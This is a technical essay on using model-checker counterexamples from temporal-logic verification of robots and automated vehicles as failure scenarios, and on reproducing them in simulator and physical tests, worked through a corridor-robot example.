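# Using model-checker counterexamples as failure scenarios for autonomous systems, and reproducing them in tests

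## Model checking, temporal properties and test scenarios

Model checking automatically determines whether a mathematical model of a system can violate a stated requirement. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) models a robot, two people and a hole on a grid of 25 squares and uses a model checker to find out whether a person could ever fall in. A person can fall in during some sequences of moves, because the hole comes to lie between the robot and that person, and the robot cannot cross in a straight line without falling in itself.

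Such a sequence is a counterexample, a step-by-step trace of the model that ends in the violation or repeats it forever. Engineers have long used counterexamples to debug designs. *A Systematic Literature Review on Counterexample Explanation* (Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues, 2021) opens with a remark by Edmund Clarke, one of the inventors of model checking, that "some people use model checking just for this feature". For a robot, vehicle or aircraft, the trace also describes a failure in enough detail that somebody can try to reproduce it in a simulator or on the real machine. The attempt may fail, because the model leaves out nearly all of the physical world and some failures exist only in the model. The machine also has failures that the model does not include.

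The first papers on model checking date from 1981, and *An introduction to model checking* (Merz, 2008) describes how the method then spread into embedded systems and communication protocols. It is now the most common formal method in robotics. In *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots*, Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues (2025) reviewed 181 papers on formal methods for these robots and found model checking in 130 of them. The next most common single method, which checks a system while it runs, appeared in 24.

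### States, transitions and traces

A state is a snapshot of everything the model tracks. For an autonomous system, this might include its position, which of its motors still work, how good its sensors are and where other vehicles are, following the list in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023). A transition is an allowed step from one state to another. A formal model, known mathematically as a transition system, consists of a set of states, a choice of initial states, and the transitions between states.

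A trace is a sequence of states. If it starts in an initial state and takes only allowed transitions, it is a run of the model. A simulator log or a recording of a real robot also becomes a trace once it is translated into the model's variables.

Merz uses a lift as an example. Its state consists of the lift's current floor, the floors with pending requests, whether the lift is moving, and in which direction. Most states have several possible next states because, for example, a passenger on the fourth floor may or may not press the button at that moment. Models represent human behaviour through this branching. The environment model is the part of the model that covers what pedestrians, other vehicles, weather and sensors may do. It usually specifies which behaviours are allowed, so if a pedestrian may either step forward or wait, the checker explores both branches, however unlikely one of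 them is.

### Requirements over time

A statement about a single state, such as "the robot is in the kitchen", is true or false in that state. Most requirements on a robot concern the order in which such things become true. Linear temporal logic (LTL) expresses them by adding a few operators to the ordinary "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "if … then" (→). Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, explain the operators with a mobile robot on an office floor that has a kitchen, a meeting room, a charger, a wifi router and a patch of epoxy. With their vocabulary the four operators look like this:

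| Operator | Holds at a step when | A robot requirement | In symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| always, **G** | φ holds at that step and at every later one | The robot always stays within wifi range | $\mathbf{G}\ \text{wifi}$ |
| eventually, **F** | φ holds at that step or at some later one | The robot reaches the charger at some time | $\mathbf{F}\ \text{charger}$ |
| next, **X** | φ holds one step later | After each visit to the kitchen the robot goes straight to the meeting room | $\mathbf{G}(\text{kitchen} \rightarrow \mathbf{X}\ \text{room})$ |
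| until, **U** | ψ holds at that step or later, and φ at every step before then | The robot stays out of the kitchen until it has reached the charger | $\neg\text{kitchen}\ \mathbf{U}\ \text{charger}$ |

The formula $\varphi\,\mathbf{U}\,\psi$ ("φ until ψ") holds at step $i$ if there is some $j \geq i$ such that ψ holds at step $j$ and φ holds at every step $k$ with $i \leq k < j$. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) calls this "strong until" because ψ must eventually hold. A robot that stays out of the kitchen forever but never recharges therefore violates the last formula in the table. "Until" also defines two of the other operators. "Eventually φ", written $\mathbf{F}\varphi$, is short for $\text{true}\ \mathbf{U}\ \varphi$, and "always φ" is short for $\neg\mathbf{F}\neg\varphi$, which means that φ never fails.

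The operators nest. $\mathbf{GF}\ \text{charger}$ means that the robot keeps returning to the charger, and $\mathbf{G}(\text{request} \rightarrow \mathbf{F}\ \text{response})$ means that every request gets a response. The order of the symbols matters. Tumova and colleagues want their robot to avoid the epoxy floor but write $\neg\mathbf{G}\ \text{epoxy}$, which looks like a slip for $\mathbf{G}\neg\text{epoxy}$. Their formula requires only that the robot is off the epoxy at some moment, so a model checker could return "true" even if the robot drives on the epoxy at other times and ruins it.

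LTL also doesn't measure elapsed time, and the length of a "step" depends on how the trace was recorded. Tumova and colleagues start a new step whenever one of the basic statements changes its truth value, so a step may last a second or an hour. Other authors record the state at fixed intervals. With an interval of a tenth of a second, the third formula in the table would require the robot to be in the meeting room a tenth of a second after any moment in the kitchen. Requirements with real-time deadlines can be written in richer languages such as signal temporal logic, which works on continuous measurements and lets the writer attach a time interval to each temporal operator.

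A model satisfies an LTL formula only if all its runs do, so a single run that violates the formula is a counterexample. The form of that run depends on the kind of requirement.

A safety property means that something bad never happens. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) made this precise. If a run violates a safety property, it has some finite beginning after which no continuation can satisfy the property, as when a robot collides with something. A liveness property means that something good eventually happens. Every finite beginning of a run can still continue in a way that satisfies it, so a robot that has not reached the charger after an hour may get there in the next minute. An "until" property combines the two. In the kitchen example, the safety part is that the robot does not enter the kitchen before it has reached the charger, and the liveness part is that it does reach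 the charger. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property combines a safety property and a liveness property in this way.

A safety violation therefore has a finite error trace, and a liveness violation has an infinite one, as Tripakis (2019) teaches in *Formal Specification*. A checker can present the infinite trace as a loop that the model can repeat forever. A tester can't watch a robot forever, so in practice the tester sets a deadline. This turns the liveness property into a safety property, such as "the robot reaches the charger within ten minutes".

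A parked robot can violate the safety property "no person ever falls into the hole", because a person can still move and fall in. The usual reason for wanting liveness properties, given in the programming newsletter Computer Things, is that a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property. This doesn't quite hold for a robot among people.

### What a checker's answer establishes

Given a model and a formula, a model checker returns "true", returns "false" with a counterexample, or runs out of time or memory without an answer.

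A result of "true" means that no run of the model violates the formula. Testing can never establish this. Azaiez and colleagues quote Edsger Dijkstra's 1969 remark that testing shows "the presence, not the absence of bugs". But the result applies only to the model. If the brakes in the model always work, "the robot never hits anyone" may be true in the model and false for a real robot on a wet floor.

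A result of "false" means that at least one run of the model violates the formula, and the counterexample is that run. The real system may not be able to do the same. A lecture slide in RWTH Aachen's *Quest for correctness* says that any such verification is "only as good as the model of the system". Merz points out that the error may come from an inaccurate abstraction, because the modeller leaves out detail to make an exhaustive check possible. *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western and colleagues, 2016), which covers a robot that hands objects to people, adds that somebody may have written the formula wrongly.

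The obvious remedy is a better model, but it may have too many states to check. Merz's lift has 6,151 states with four floors, 35,721 with five and 194,556 with six, and each extra floor multiplies the total computing resources needed for checking by about ten. A robot model can be even larger, since two things that move independently on a grid of 100 by 100 squares have a hundred million joint positions, without counting speed or heading. Dennis and colleagues met the same limit. The robots in the original experiment moved through continuous space, but the checker needed a finite number of states, so the model used the 25 squares.

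Webster and colleagues describe a trade-off between realism and "coverability", meaning how much of its own model a technique can examine. Model checking covers every behaviour of a crude model. Simulation can run the robot's real code with approximately realistic physics, but it only samples the possible situations. Physical experiments are the most realistic, but few can be run because they need equipment, safety assessments and often volunteers, and some situations are too dangerous to stage with a person in them.

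Counterexamples are attractive because they link the two ends of this scale. An exhaustive search of a crude model can find combinations of events that a human tester would not have thought of, which helps in choosing the few runs to try in the simulator or on the track. Regulators have so far concentrated on the realistic end. A proposed UN regulation on automated driving combines virtual, track and real-world testing, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), and UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must ensure that their test environments, including virtual tools, meet strict credibility criteria. Model checking is not one of those three kinds of testing, so a counterexample probably has to be turned into a test before regulators will give it much weight.

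### Four levels of scenario

Turning a trace into a test requires a scenario, which describes who does what and when around the system under test (usually called the ego vehicle in driving tests). *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) distinguishes three levels of detail: functional, logical and concrete. A fourth level, the abstract scenario, was introduced in 2021 between the functional and logical levels.

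A right turn at a junction, an example from *SceML* (2021), shows how the levels of scenario description differ. The functional scenario says in plain language that the ego vehicle turns right and a bike crosses the street. The logical scenario replaces the words with numerical ranges, here a lane width of 2.5 to 3.5 metres, an ego speed of 1.0 to 2.0 metres per second and a bike speed of 0.8 to 1.2 metres per second. A concrete scenario picks one value from each range, such as a lane width of 3.0 metres, an ego speed of 1.3 metres per second and a bike speed of 1.0 metres per second. In steps of 0.1, even these three short ranges give 11 × 11 × 5 = 605 concrete scenarios. *SceML* has no abstract level, but an abstract version could be the formula $\mathbf{F}(\text{ego turning} \wedge \text{bike on crossing})$, which states what has to happen without specifying how.

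Menzel and colleagues stress that only concrete scenarios can be used directly in a test. Even then, the tester has to add how the vehicle should behave.

A counterexample gives every variable a value in every state, but the values are coarse. "Pedestrian near" might cover anything from half a metre to three metres, and a step may have no fixed length in seconds. Many physical runs therefore fit the same trace, and they share a constraint on the order of events. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2025) defines an abstract scenario as a set of concrete scenarios that a temporal-logic formula picks out from everything a "world model" allows. A counterexample fits this definition, and its formula lists the states in order, $s_0 \wedge \mathbf{X}(s_1 \wedge \mathbf{X}(s_2 \wedge \dots))$. It is unusually narrow for an abstract scenario because it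 follows a single path through the model, but a simulator cannot run it yet.

To turn an abstract scenario into a concrete one, someone must first write a logical scenario, which sets how many metres "near" is. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC* (Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) automates a comparable process for traffic scenarios such as overtaking. A solver finds a plan in discrete steps, a motion planner turns the plan into trajectories, and a monitor (a program that checks whether a property held in a trace) compares the result with the original description. The tester should keep the abstract scenario because this last step needs it. Neurohr and colleagues judge logical scenarios easier to sample from, but abstract ones better for deciding whether a given run belongs to the scenario.

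Unlike an ordinary written scenario, a counterexample fixes the robot's moves as well as those of the people around it, but in a test the robot has to choose its own. Neurohr and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "concrete scenario": a complete record of where everyone was at each moment, and a starting scene from which the participants then act. A test needs a starting scene, and the robot may not then repeat the moves it made in the counterexample.

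### The procedure in order

1. Engineers write a formal model of the system and its surroundings, state the requirement as a temporal property, and run a model checker, which returns a counterexample if the property fails.
2. They check that the modelled system could actually produce the trace, and set it aside as spurious if it depends on an inaccuracy of the model.
3. They read the trace as a functional or an ethical failure, working out what the robot did, what else it could have done and who came to harm.
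4. They choose real positions, speeds and times for the abstract values, a step with the name of concretisation, and write a monitor for the property.
5. They replay the situation in software and in a simulator, and count the failure as reproduced only if a run both matches the scenario and violates the same property.
6. They take the scenario to a test track or a real robot, with dummies or other stand-ins wherever a person would be in danger.
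7. Where the model and the tests disagree, they look for the cause in the model, the property, the simulator or the test itself, correct it, and run the checker again.

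## How a model checker finds and reports a counterexample

The search is easiest to follow on a model small enough to work through by hand. A robot drives along a corridor of numbered cells, and a person may step into cell 6. The state is $(x, v, p, s)$, where $x$ is the robot's cell, $v$ is its speed in cells per step, $p$ is 1 when the person is in cell 6, and $s$ is 1 when the robot's sensor reports the person. The robot starts in $(0,2,0,0)$. At each step all four variables change at once, and the new values, marked with a prime, depend only on the old ones:

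$$x' = x+v \qquad\qquad s' = p$$

$$v' = \begin{cases}\max(v-1,\,0) & \text{if } s=1\\ 2 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad p' \in \begin{cases}\{1\} & \text{if } p=1\\ \{0,1\} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The rule for $p$ is the environment model. The person may enter at any step, or never, and stays after entering. Nothing else in the model involves a choice. The required property is $\mathbf{G}\neg(x=6 \wedge p=1)$, which means the robot is never in cell 6 while the person is there.

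The robot brakes late because the sensor reports the person one step after they enter, and the speed drops one step after that. If the person enters at step 1, the speed drops at step 3, and the robot's first shortened move is from step 3 to step 4.

### Searching for a safety violation

The standard method for safety properties is breadth-first search, which spreads out from the initial states one step at a time. TLA+ is a language for specifying systems, and TLA+ docs' *Model-Checking Safety Properties* shows readers how to write a small checker for it that works like this:

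1. Put every initial state in a queue and record that it has no predecessor.
2. Take the state at the front of the queue. If the property fails there, stop and report a trace.
3. Otherwise, compute every state that can follow it in one step.
4. Add each one that has not come up before to the back of the queue, and record the current state as its predecessor.
5. Go back to the second instruction. If the queue is empty, the property holds in every reachable state.

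In the corridor the search reaches one state at step 0, two at step 1, three at step 2 and four at step 3. One of the last four, $(6,2,0,0)$, is harmless because nobody has entered. The others are collisions. To get a trace, the checker starts from a collision, looks up its predecessor, then the predecessor of that state, and so on to the start, and reverses the list. From $(6,1,1,1)$ it goes back through $(4,2,1,1)$ and $(2,2,1,0)$ to $(0,2,0,0)$. These are the three counterexamples:

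| Step | Person enters at step 1 | Person enters at step 2 | Person enters at step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0,2,0,0) | (0,2,0,0) | (0,2,0,0) |
| 1 | (2,2,1,0) | (2,2,0,0) | (2,2,0,0) |
| 2 | (4,2,1,1) | (4,2,1,0) | (4,2,0,0) |
| 3 | (6,1,1,1) | (6,2,1,1) | (6,2,1,0) |

If the person enters at step 1, the robot has slowed to speed 1 by the time it hits them. If they enter at step 2, the sensor first reports them at the moment of impact, and if they enter at step 3, it has still not reported them when the robot hits them. No counterexample is longer than these, because in every run of this model the robot is in cell 6 only at step 3.

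A checker normally stops at the first violation, so it reports only one of the three, and which one depends on the arbitrary order in which the program lists the next states. The person enters at step 3 in the trace if "stays out" is listed before "enters", and at step 1 if the order is reversed. A tester who saw only the entry at step 3 might dismiss it as a person jumping in front of a moving robot, and would miss the case where the robot had the person in view and still failed to stop. It therefore helps to collect more than one trace, either by letting the search continue after an error or by excluding the trace already found and running the checker again.

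Each of these traces is as short as possible because the search removes every state at distance $n$ from the queue before any state at distance $n+1$. If a collision were reachable in two steps, the search would have found it earlier. Mycroft (2018), in *Hoare Logic and Model Checking*, calls the stored predecessors "breadcrumbs" and notes that they make the path back quick to find.

*Model Checking TLA+ Specifications* (Yu, Manolios and Lamport, 1999) describes TLC, a model checker for TLA+. To save space, TLC stores a 64-bit checksum of each state it has visited, with a pointer to the predecessor. Following the pointers gives only a list of checksums, so TLC repeats the search along that list to recover the actual states. If two states shared a checksum, TLC would treat the later one as already visited and skip it, although this is unlikely with 64 bits. TLC guarantees a shortest trace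 only when it runs as a single thread, presumably because parallel threads can get ahead of one another.

The main alternative is depth-first search, which follows one run as far as it goes before backing up to try another branch. It can take a very long way round. Lindsey and Pecheur, in *Simulation-Based Verification of Autonomous Controllers via Livingstone PathFinder*, tried both on software that diagnoses faults in a spacecraft. Depth-first search went through 8,648 states in almost three hours before it found an error, 16 steps deep. Breadth-first search found one 3 steps deep after 154 states and about four minutes. In the corridor it could be worse still. The corridor as defined has no end, so a depth-first search that always tried "stays out" first would follow the robot down it for ever. (A modeller would normally add a last cell, and even breadth-first search would need one before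 it could ever answer "true".)

A short trace helps a tester because it has fewer events to stage. But the shortest failure is not necessarily the most likely or the most serious.

Both searches list states one by one. *Towards Automatic Verification of Autonomous Systems* describes symbolic checkers, which handle whole sets of states at once and represent each set by a logical condition that its members satisfy. For example, the condition "$x=4$ and $v=2$" represents all the states with those values, whatever the values of $p$ and $s$. The symbolic approach helps most when the states have a lot of regular structure. TLC's designers preferred to list states, partly because listing them seemed to work at least as well for systems whose parts run at their own pace.

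### Searching for a loop

Suppose the robot's charger is in cell 8 and the requirement is that the robot eventually reaches cell 8 or beyond, $\mathbf{F}(x \geq 8)$. A counterexample is now an infinite run. In a model with finitely many states, an infinite run must revisit some state, so the checker can look for a loop. *The Model Checker SPIN* (Holzmann, 1997) describes how SPIN, Holzmann's widely used checker, does this.

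**Negate the property.** The negation of $\mathbf{F}(x \geq 8)$ is $\mathbf{G}(x<8)$, which is true of exactly the bad runs.

**The model checker turns the negation into an automaton.** A Büchi automaton is a finite state machine that reads an infinite run. It accepts the run if it can pass through an accepting state infinitely often. The automaton for $\mathbf{G}(x<8)$ needs only one state, which is accepting. Its only transition leads back to the same state and can be taken only when $x<8$.

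The checker takes the **product** of the model and the automaton, running the two in lockstep. Each product state pairs a model state with an automaton state, and the product can take a step only if both can. Once the robot reaches cell 8, the automaton has no next step, so the checker drops that run. This leaves 11 states, even though the corridor is endless.

SPIN uses two nested depth-first searches to look for an accepting state that can reach itself. The outer search looks for accepting states reachable from the start. When it has finished exploring from one, the inner search checks whether any path leads back to that state.

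**Report the path to the loop, then the loop.** In the corridor, the only loop is at $(7,0,1,1)$:

$$(0,2,0,0),\ (2,2,1,0),\ (4,2,1,1),\ (6,1,1,1),\ \big[(7,0,1,1)\big]^{\omega}$$

The symbol $\omega$ means that the bracketed part repeats forever. The person enters at step 1. The robot drives straight through them, because no rule in the model makes it stop after a collision, and then comes to rest in cell 7. It stays there because the sensor keeps reporting the person, who is now behind it. The robot therefore has a second fault, which the safety check did not reveal: it brakes for people it has already passed.

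The checker uses the negated property so that it only has to find one run that the model and the automaton share. If no run of the model starts the way a bad run does, the product is empty and there is nothing to search.

The nested search needs only two extra bits of memory per state and is certain to find an accepting loop if there is one, though not every such loop. But Schwoon and Esparza write in *A Note on On-The-Fly Verification Algorithms* that it "tends to produce rather long counterexamples". They compare it with algorithms that look for groups of states that can all reach one another. These use more memory, but they can stop as soon as they have explored all the transitions of a counterexample, and they tend to return shorter ones. I expect the shorter trace to be worth the extra memory for somebody who has to stage the events in a laboratory, provided the model still fits in memory.

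Some loops are not worth testing. For example, if the model also let the person leave cell 6, it would still contain a run in which they never leave, even though they could at every step. A fairness constraint excludes such runs. SPIN offers a weak form, which requires a process to eventually take a transition that stays available to it forever. Whether to add the constraint depends on whether the excluded behaviour is realistic, and a person may well stand in a corridor long enough to make a robot miss a delivery deadline.

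### Bounded model checking

Another approach turns the search into a logic puzzle. Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, in *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs*, introduced bounded model checking in 1999. The checker fixes a number of steps $k$ and writes one large formula that is satisfiable exactly when a counterexample of that length exists. For a safety property $\mathbf{G}P$ the formula is

$$I(s_0)\ \wedge\ \bigwedge_{i=0}^{k-1} T(s_i, s_{i+1})\ \wedge\ \bigvee_{i=0}^{k} \neg P(s_i)$$

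Here $I(s_0)$ means that $s_0$ is an initial state, $T(s_i,s_{i+1})$ means that the model allows the step from $s_i$ to $s_{i+1}$, and the last part means that the property fails at some point on the path. The checker passes this formula to a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true. If the solver finds such values, they are the counterexample. If there are none, the checker raises $k$ and tries again. TU Graz's *Model Checking* (2024) presents this loop.

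For the corridor, the formula has no solution at $k=0$, 1 or 2, because the robot has not reached cell 6, but it has three solutions at $k=3$. The person's position at steps 1, 2 and 3 determines everything else. Since the person cannot leave after entering, the only values of $(p_1,p_2,p_3)$ that end in a collision are $(1,1,1)$, $(0,1,1)$ and $(0,0,1)$, which are the three columns of the table. A tester can collect all three by adding a condition after each solution to rule it out and calling the solver again, until the fourth call finds no solution.

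For a liveness property, the formula must also require a loop, so it includes the condition that the last state has a transition back to some state on the path:

$$\bigvee_{l=0}^{k} T(s_k, s_l)$$

Biere and colleagues illustrate this with a three-bit shift register that should be empty after three shifts. They planted a bug that makes each shift bring in a 1 instead of a 0. With a bound of $k=2$, the solver can set every bit to 1 in all three states, and the register then stays full forever. A bound of $k=0$ would be enough, because shifting a full register leaves it full. The method returns shortest counterexamples only if the checker starts at $k=0$ and raises the bound one step at a time.

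Bounded checking often finds errors quickly and uses much less memory than earlier symbolic methods. But if it finds no counterexample of up to 20 steps, one of 21 steps may still exist. In theory there is always a bound beyond which no search is necessary, but Biere and colleagues' general bound is the number of states multiplied by a factor exponential in the length of the property, which is too large to be practical for most real models. Katoen (2019) therefore tells students to think of the method as a way to find bugs rather than to verify a system.

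That matters little to someone looking for failure scenarios. Slow failures are a bigger problem. If a robot fails only after its battery has drained for an hour, and each step in the model represents a tenth of a second, the formula needs 36,000 copies of the transition rules. A coarser model of the battery would probably help more than a faster solver.

### Probabilities instead of possibilities

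So far the person has been free to enter or stay out, and the checker has ignored how likely each is. Suppose instead that, at each step, a person who is still outside enters with probability 0.1. The model is now a Markov chain, in which every transition has a probability, and the requirement might be that the probability of a collision is at most 0.2. A probabilistic checker adds up the three ways to collide:

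$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.9^2 \times 0.1 = 0.1 + 0.09 + 0.081 = 0.271$$

The requirement fails, but no single trace shows it. The most likely collision has a probability of only 0.1, and the two most likely together reach 0.19. That is not enough to exceed the limit, so the counterexample must include all three traces. If the limit were 0.15, the entries at steps 1 and 2 would be enough.

By default, a probabilistic model checker outputs only a probability. Finding a set of paths to serve as a counterexample requires a separate algorithm, as Ábrahám, Becker and colleagues explain in *Counterexample Generation for Discrete-Time Markov Models* (2014). In *Counterexamples in Model Checking*, Debbi (2018) found that the well-known probabilistic checkers PRISM and MRMC could not generate counterexamples themselves, and that users relied on add-on tools such as DiPro and COMICS.

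Many sets of paths may have a total probability above the limit. In one of Debbi's examples, the limit is 0.5 and five paths violate the requirement, with a total probability of 0.81. Three of them, with probabilities of 0.25, 0.15 and 0.12, add up to 0.52. A different set of three, with probabilities of 0.25, 0.2 and 0.15, adds up to 0.6. Debbi prefers the second set because no smaller set exceeds the limit and no other set of three is more probable.

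Han, Katoen and Damman (2009) showed in *Counterexample Generation in Probabilistic Model Checking* that finding the most probable violating path is a shortest-path problem. They give each transition of probability $q$ the length $-\log q$. Multiplying probabilities then corresponds to adding lengths, so the shortest violating path is the most probable one. The next-shortest paths make up the rest of the counterexample.

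The set can be enormous when the robot also has choices to make. *Counterexamples for Robotic Planning Explained in Structured Language* (Feng, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2018) instead uses a critical subsystem, a part of the model that is enough by itself to exceed the limit. Its example is a warehouse robot that moves among nine cells and sometimes drifts into the wrong one. When the robot tries to go east from the charging station, it ends up in the cell to the south with probability 0.1. The probability that it enters the human zone must be at most 0.3, and the counterexample is a subsystem of six cells, together with the robot's choice of action in each. Feng and colleagues find both the subsystem and the fewest template sentences that describe these choices in a single calculation. Four sentences are enough, including "The robot moves south when north of pick-up area."

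A tester can stage only one path at a time, and the most probable one is a sensible place to start. Staging it shows that the collision can happen, but not that it happens too often. The tester needs roughly 160 runs to distinguish a collision rate of 0.271 from the permitted 0.2 with reasonable confidence, and in those runs the person has to enter at random at the rate in the model. If people enter the real corridor at a different rate, 0.271 is not a reliable estimate of the collision rate there.

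### Witness traces

A model checker can also find a way to reach a desired state. The TLA+ tutorial uses a puzzle from the film *Die Hard 3*, which is to measure out 4 gallons of water with a 3-gallon jug and a 5-gallon jug. The model allows filling, emptying and pouring, and the checker tests the property that no jug ever holds 4 gallons. This property is false, and the counterexample is the sequence of steps that solves the puzzle.

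Testers do the same with what Debbi calls trap properties, which state that a wanted situation never occurs. One trap property for each state of a model yields a set of tests that visits them all, and researchers have also used witness traces to generate driving tests. In the corridor, a tester who wants the robot to notice somebody ahead can ask the checker to prove $\mathbf{G}(s=0)$, that the sensor never reports a person. The shortest counterexample is

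$$(0,2,0,0),\ (2,2,1,0),\ (4,2,1,1)$$

It ends with the robot in cell 4, moving at speed 2, and the person in view two cells ahead. In the model, the robot will hit the person on the next step, but a real robot with better brakes might not, and the test checks whether it does.

The property that a failure trace violates is the requirement itself, so the tester can use it to judge the run. A witness trace violates a property that nobody wanted to hold, so the tester needs a separate requirement, which here would be the original one about collisions. If the robot reaches the situation and meets that requirement, it passes the test.

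Witness traces may also contain failures the tester did not ask for. The shortest counterexample to "the robot never stops" is the run that ends in cell 7, where the robot stops only after driving through the person. It makes sense to check a witness trace against all the other requirements before using it as an example of normal behaviour.

If the checker finds that a trap property is true, the situation cannot occur in the model. "The robot never stops before cell 6" is true in the corridor model, so there is no run in which the robot brakes in time. This result depends partly on the starting state. If the person were already in cell 6 at step 0, the robot would pass through cells 2 and 4 and stop in cell 5. An unreachable situation is therefore a reason to check the model's assumptions as well as the robot.

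### Checking the program itself

All these methods work on a model, so somebody has to make sure that the model matches the robot's software. One way is to translate the software into a model automatically. Simmons and colleagues did this for Livingstone, a NASA program that diagnoses spacecraft faults by comparing sensor readings with a description of the hardware. Their translator turned these descriptions into the input language of a symbolic model checker. Checking the translated descriptions uncovered several minor bugs in the one for the Deep Space One spacecraft, which engineers had already tested extensively, and several significant bugs in the descriptions of two mobile robots.

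The checker reported counterexamples in its own language, with different variable names, so the translator kept a dictionary for converting them back. Simmons and colleagues were more concerned that a trace lists the states that led to the problem but does not identify which transitions caused it.

Program model checking avoids the translation by running the real code. The checker controls every source of variation, such as the order in which parallel processes run or the outcome of a random choice, and backs up to try each alternative. Java PathFinder does this for compiled Java programs, using a purpose-built Java virtual machine. Agent JPF extends it to programs that choose actions based on explicit beliefs and goals, so a property can refer to the program's beliefs at the time it acted. Dennis and colleagues used Agent JPF for their robot on the grid of 25 squares.

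Livingstone PathFinder, the tool used for the comparison of search strategies above, runs the Livingstone diagnosis program against a simulated spacecraft. A script lists the commands and faults to combine. At each step the tool applies the next event to the simulator, then passes the new sensor readings and any command, but not any fault, to the diagnosis program. It then compares the diagnosis with what is actually broken in the simulator. The tool saves the state before each step so that it can return to it and try a different event.

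Lindsey and Pecheur applied it to the propulsion system of the X-34, a prototype space vehicle. The model has about $10^{55}$ states, far too many to explore, and their larger script covered 10,216. The number of errors depended heavily on how they defined an error. When they required one of the suggested diagnoses to match the simulated faults exactly, they got 9,621 errors, only 137 of them nontrivial. The trivial errors included missed faults that had no symptoms yet, such as a stuck valve that nobody had tried to move. When they reported an error only if every suggested diagnosis included a fault that had not occurred, they got five errors, all nontrivial.

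In one of the five, a valve stuck open after a command to close it. The program diagnosed a fault in the sensor that reports the valve's position, or an unknown fault. Replaying the events in Livingstone's ordinary test program gave the same wrong diagnosis, and specialists fixed it by adjusting the estimated probabilities of the faults. Replaying another error, from an earlier experiment, gave a different list of possible faults. The cause was a bug in how Livingstone restored saved states, which the search relied on whenever it backtracked. So even a trace from the real program can contain errors introduced by the checking, and it's worth replaying outside the checker.

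Running real code is also slow. Livingstone PathFinder managed about 50 states a minute on a workstation of the time. Some tools, such as Mc SimGrid, save memory by not storing states. Laurent, Jéron and Quinson describe Mc SimGrid in *Towards Efficient Verification of Parallel Applications with Mc SimGrid* (2025). It runs parallel programs, mostly unmodified, and checks for errors such as processes waiting for each other forever. Because depth-first search can get stuck in a large region without bugs, Laurent and colleagues let the search jump at random to unexplored branches elsewhere. After finding a bug, their tool looks for the critical transition, the step in the trace that separates correct runs from failing ones. In all three corridor traces, that step is the person's entry, which makes a previously avoidable collision certain.

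The great advantage of program checking is that it seldom reports a spurious counterexample caused by a bad model of the software. However, the software's surroundings are still modeled. Lindsey and Pecheur used the same description of the hardware for the diagnosis program and the simulator. This let them concentrate on the diagnosis algorithm, but they acknowledge that it ignores differences between the description and the physical system, "a main source of problems in developing model-based applications". In their example, a relief valve can work normally, stick open or stick closed. A search of that model can't return a trace in which the valve sticks halfway, although a real valve can do so.

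## Checking that the trace could really happen

Physical tests are costly to set up, so it makes sense to examine the trace at a desk first. Lewis, Comella-Dorda and colleagues (2001), in *Model-Based Verification*, attribute a counterexample to a wrongly written property, an error in the model, or a potential defect in the system. To tell these apart, an engineer can ask whether the real system could take every step of the trace and, if it did, whether anyone would object.

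| Source | Could it happen? | Would anyone object? | Typical sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the model | No | Does not matter | The trace contains an impossible state or an impossible jump between states |
| Wrongly written property | Yes | No | The property fails on runs that everyone considers normal |
| Potential defect in the system | Yes | Yes | Every step agrees with the specification, and the outcome is still bad |

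A model can have missing or invalid states, or missing initial values. If the corridor model didn't fix the starting cell, the checker could report a collision at step 0, with the robot and the person both in cell 6. A property can also be written wrongly. If a step lasts a tenth of a second, every visit to the kitchen violates the office robot's rule about going straight from the kitchen to the meeting room.

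Lewis and colleagues check the property first, then the model, and suspect the system only if they find no fault in either. Even then they call the defect "potential", because domain experts and users still have to confirm it. They also warn that a single trace can have more than one of these sources. The corridor trace in which the person enters at step 3 is hard to classify for this reason. The robot and the person arrive in cell 6 in the same step, so the person is really walking into the robot, and better braking would not help. One engineer might blame the property, which forbids all contact whoever causes it, and another might blame the environment model for letting people walk into a moving robot.

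A trace is easier to judge if the model has already passed some simple checks. Lewis and colleagues recommend spending the first few rounds on properties that the system obviously should have. For example, a screen saver should appear after a certain time without input, and it should never appear together with a critical alarm. Failures at this stage often come from mistakes in the model. For the corridor robot, a sensible first check is that it gets past cell 6 if nobody enters.

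### Assumptions about people and surroundings

Engineers can compare the model of a robot with the robot's design, but they have no such reference for pedestrians. The modeller has to decide what pedestrians may do, and can make their behaviour too hostile or too mild.

An earlier tutorial by Merz assumes a hostile environment. It checks the Needham–Schroeder protocol, which two parties use to confirm each other's identity over an insecure network. The model lets an intruder intercept, store, replay and make up messages so that the checker can find an attack. SPIN found one in a fraction of a second. Other researchers had already discovered the flaw, also with model checking, after it had gone unnoticed for about 17 years.

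The intruder cannot decrypt messages meant for somebody else, and it can store only one message at a time. The decryption rule is an assumption about the world, and without it hardly any protocol would be safe. The memory limit only keeps the model small, as does a rule that each honest party takes part in a single run of the protocol. Merz acknowledges that, because of the single-run rule, the model will miss errors that arise when several runs interfere.

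If the model doesn't limit a pedestrian's speed, the pedestrian could cross a road in one step. Nobody can reproduce that in a test, and a checker that stops at the first violation may report only that trace. Restricting the environment too much is worse, because the checker returns "true" and there is no trace to reveal the mistake.

In the corridor, suppose that people reach cell 6 through a door, and that the door locks whenever the robot is less than four cells away. The modeller can then add a rule for the step in which the person enters:

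$$p=0 \wedge p'=1\ \rightarrow\ |x'-6| \geq 4$$

At step 1 the robot is in cell 2, exactly four cells away. At step 2 it is two cells away, and at step 3 it has arrived. The rule therefore excludes the counterexamples in which the person enters at step 2 or step 3, leaving only the one in which the person enters at step 1. This is the most useful of the original three because it is the only one in which the sensor reports the person before the impact.

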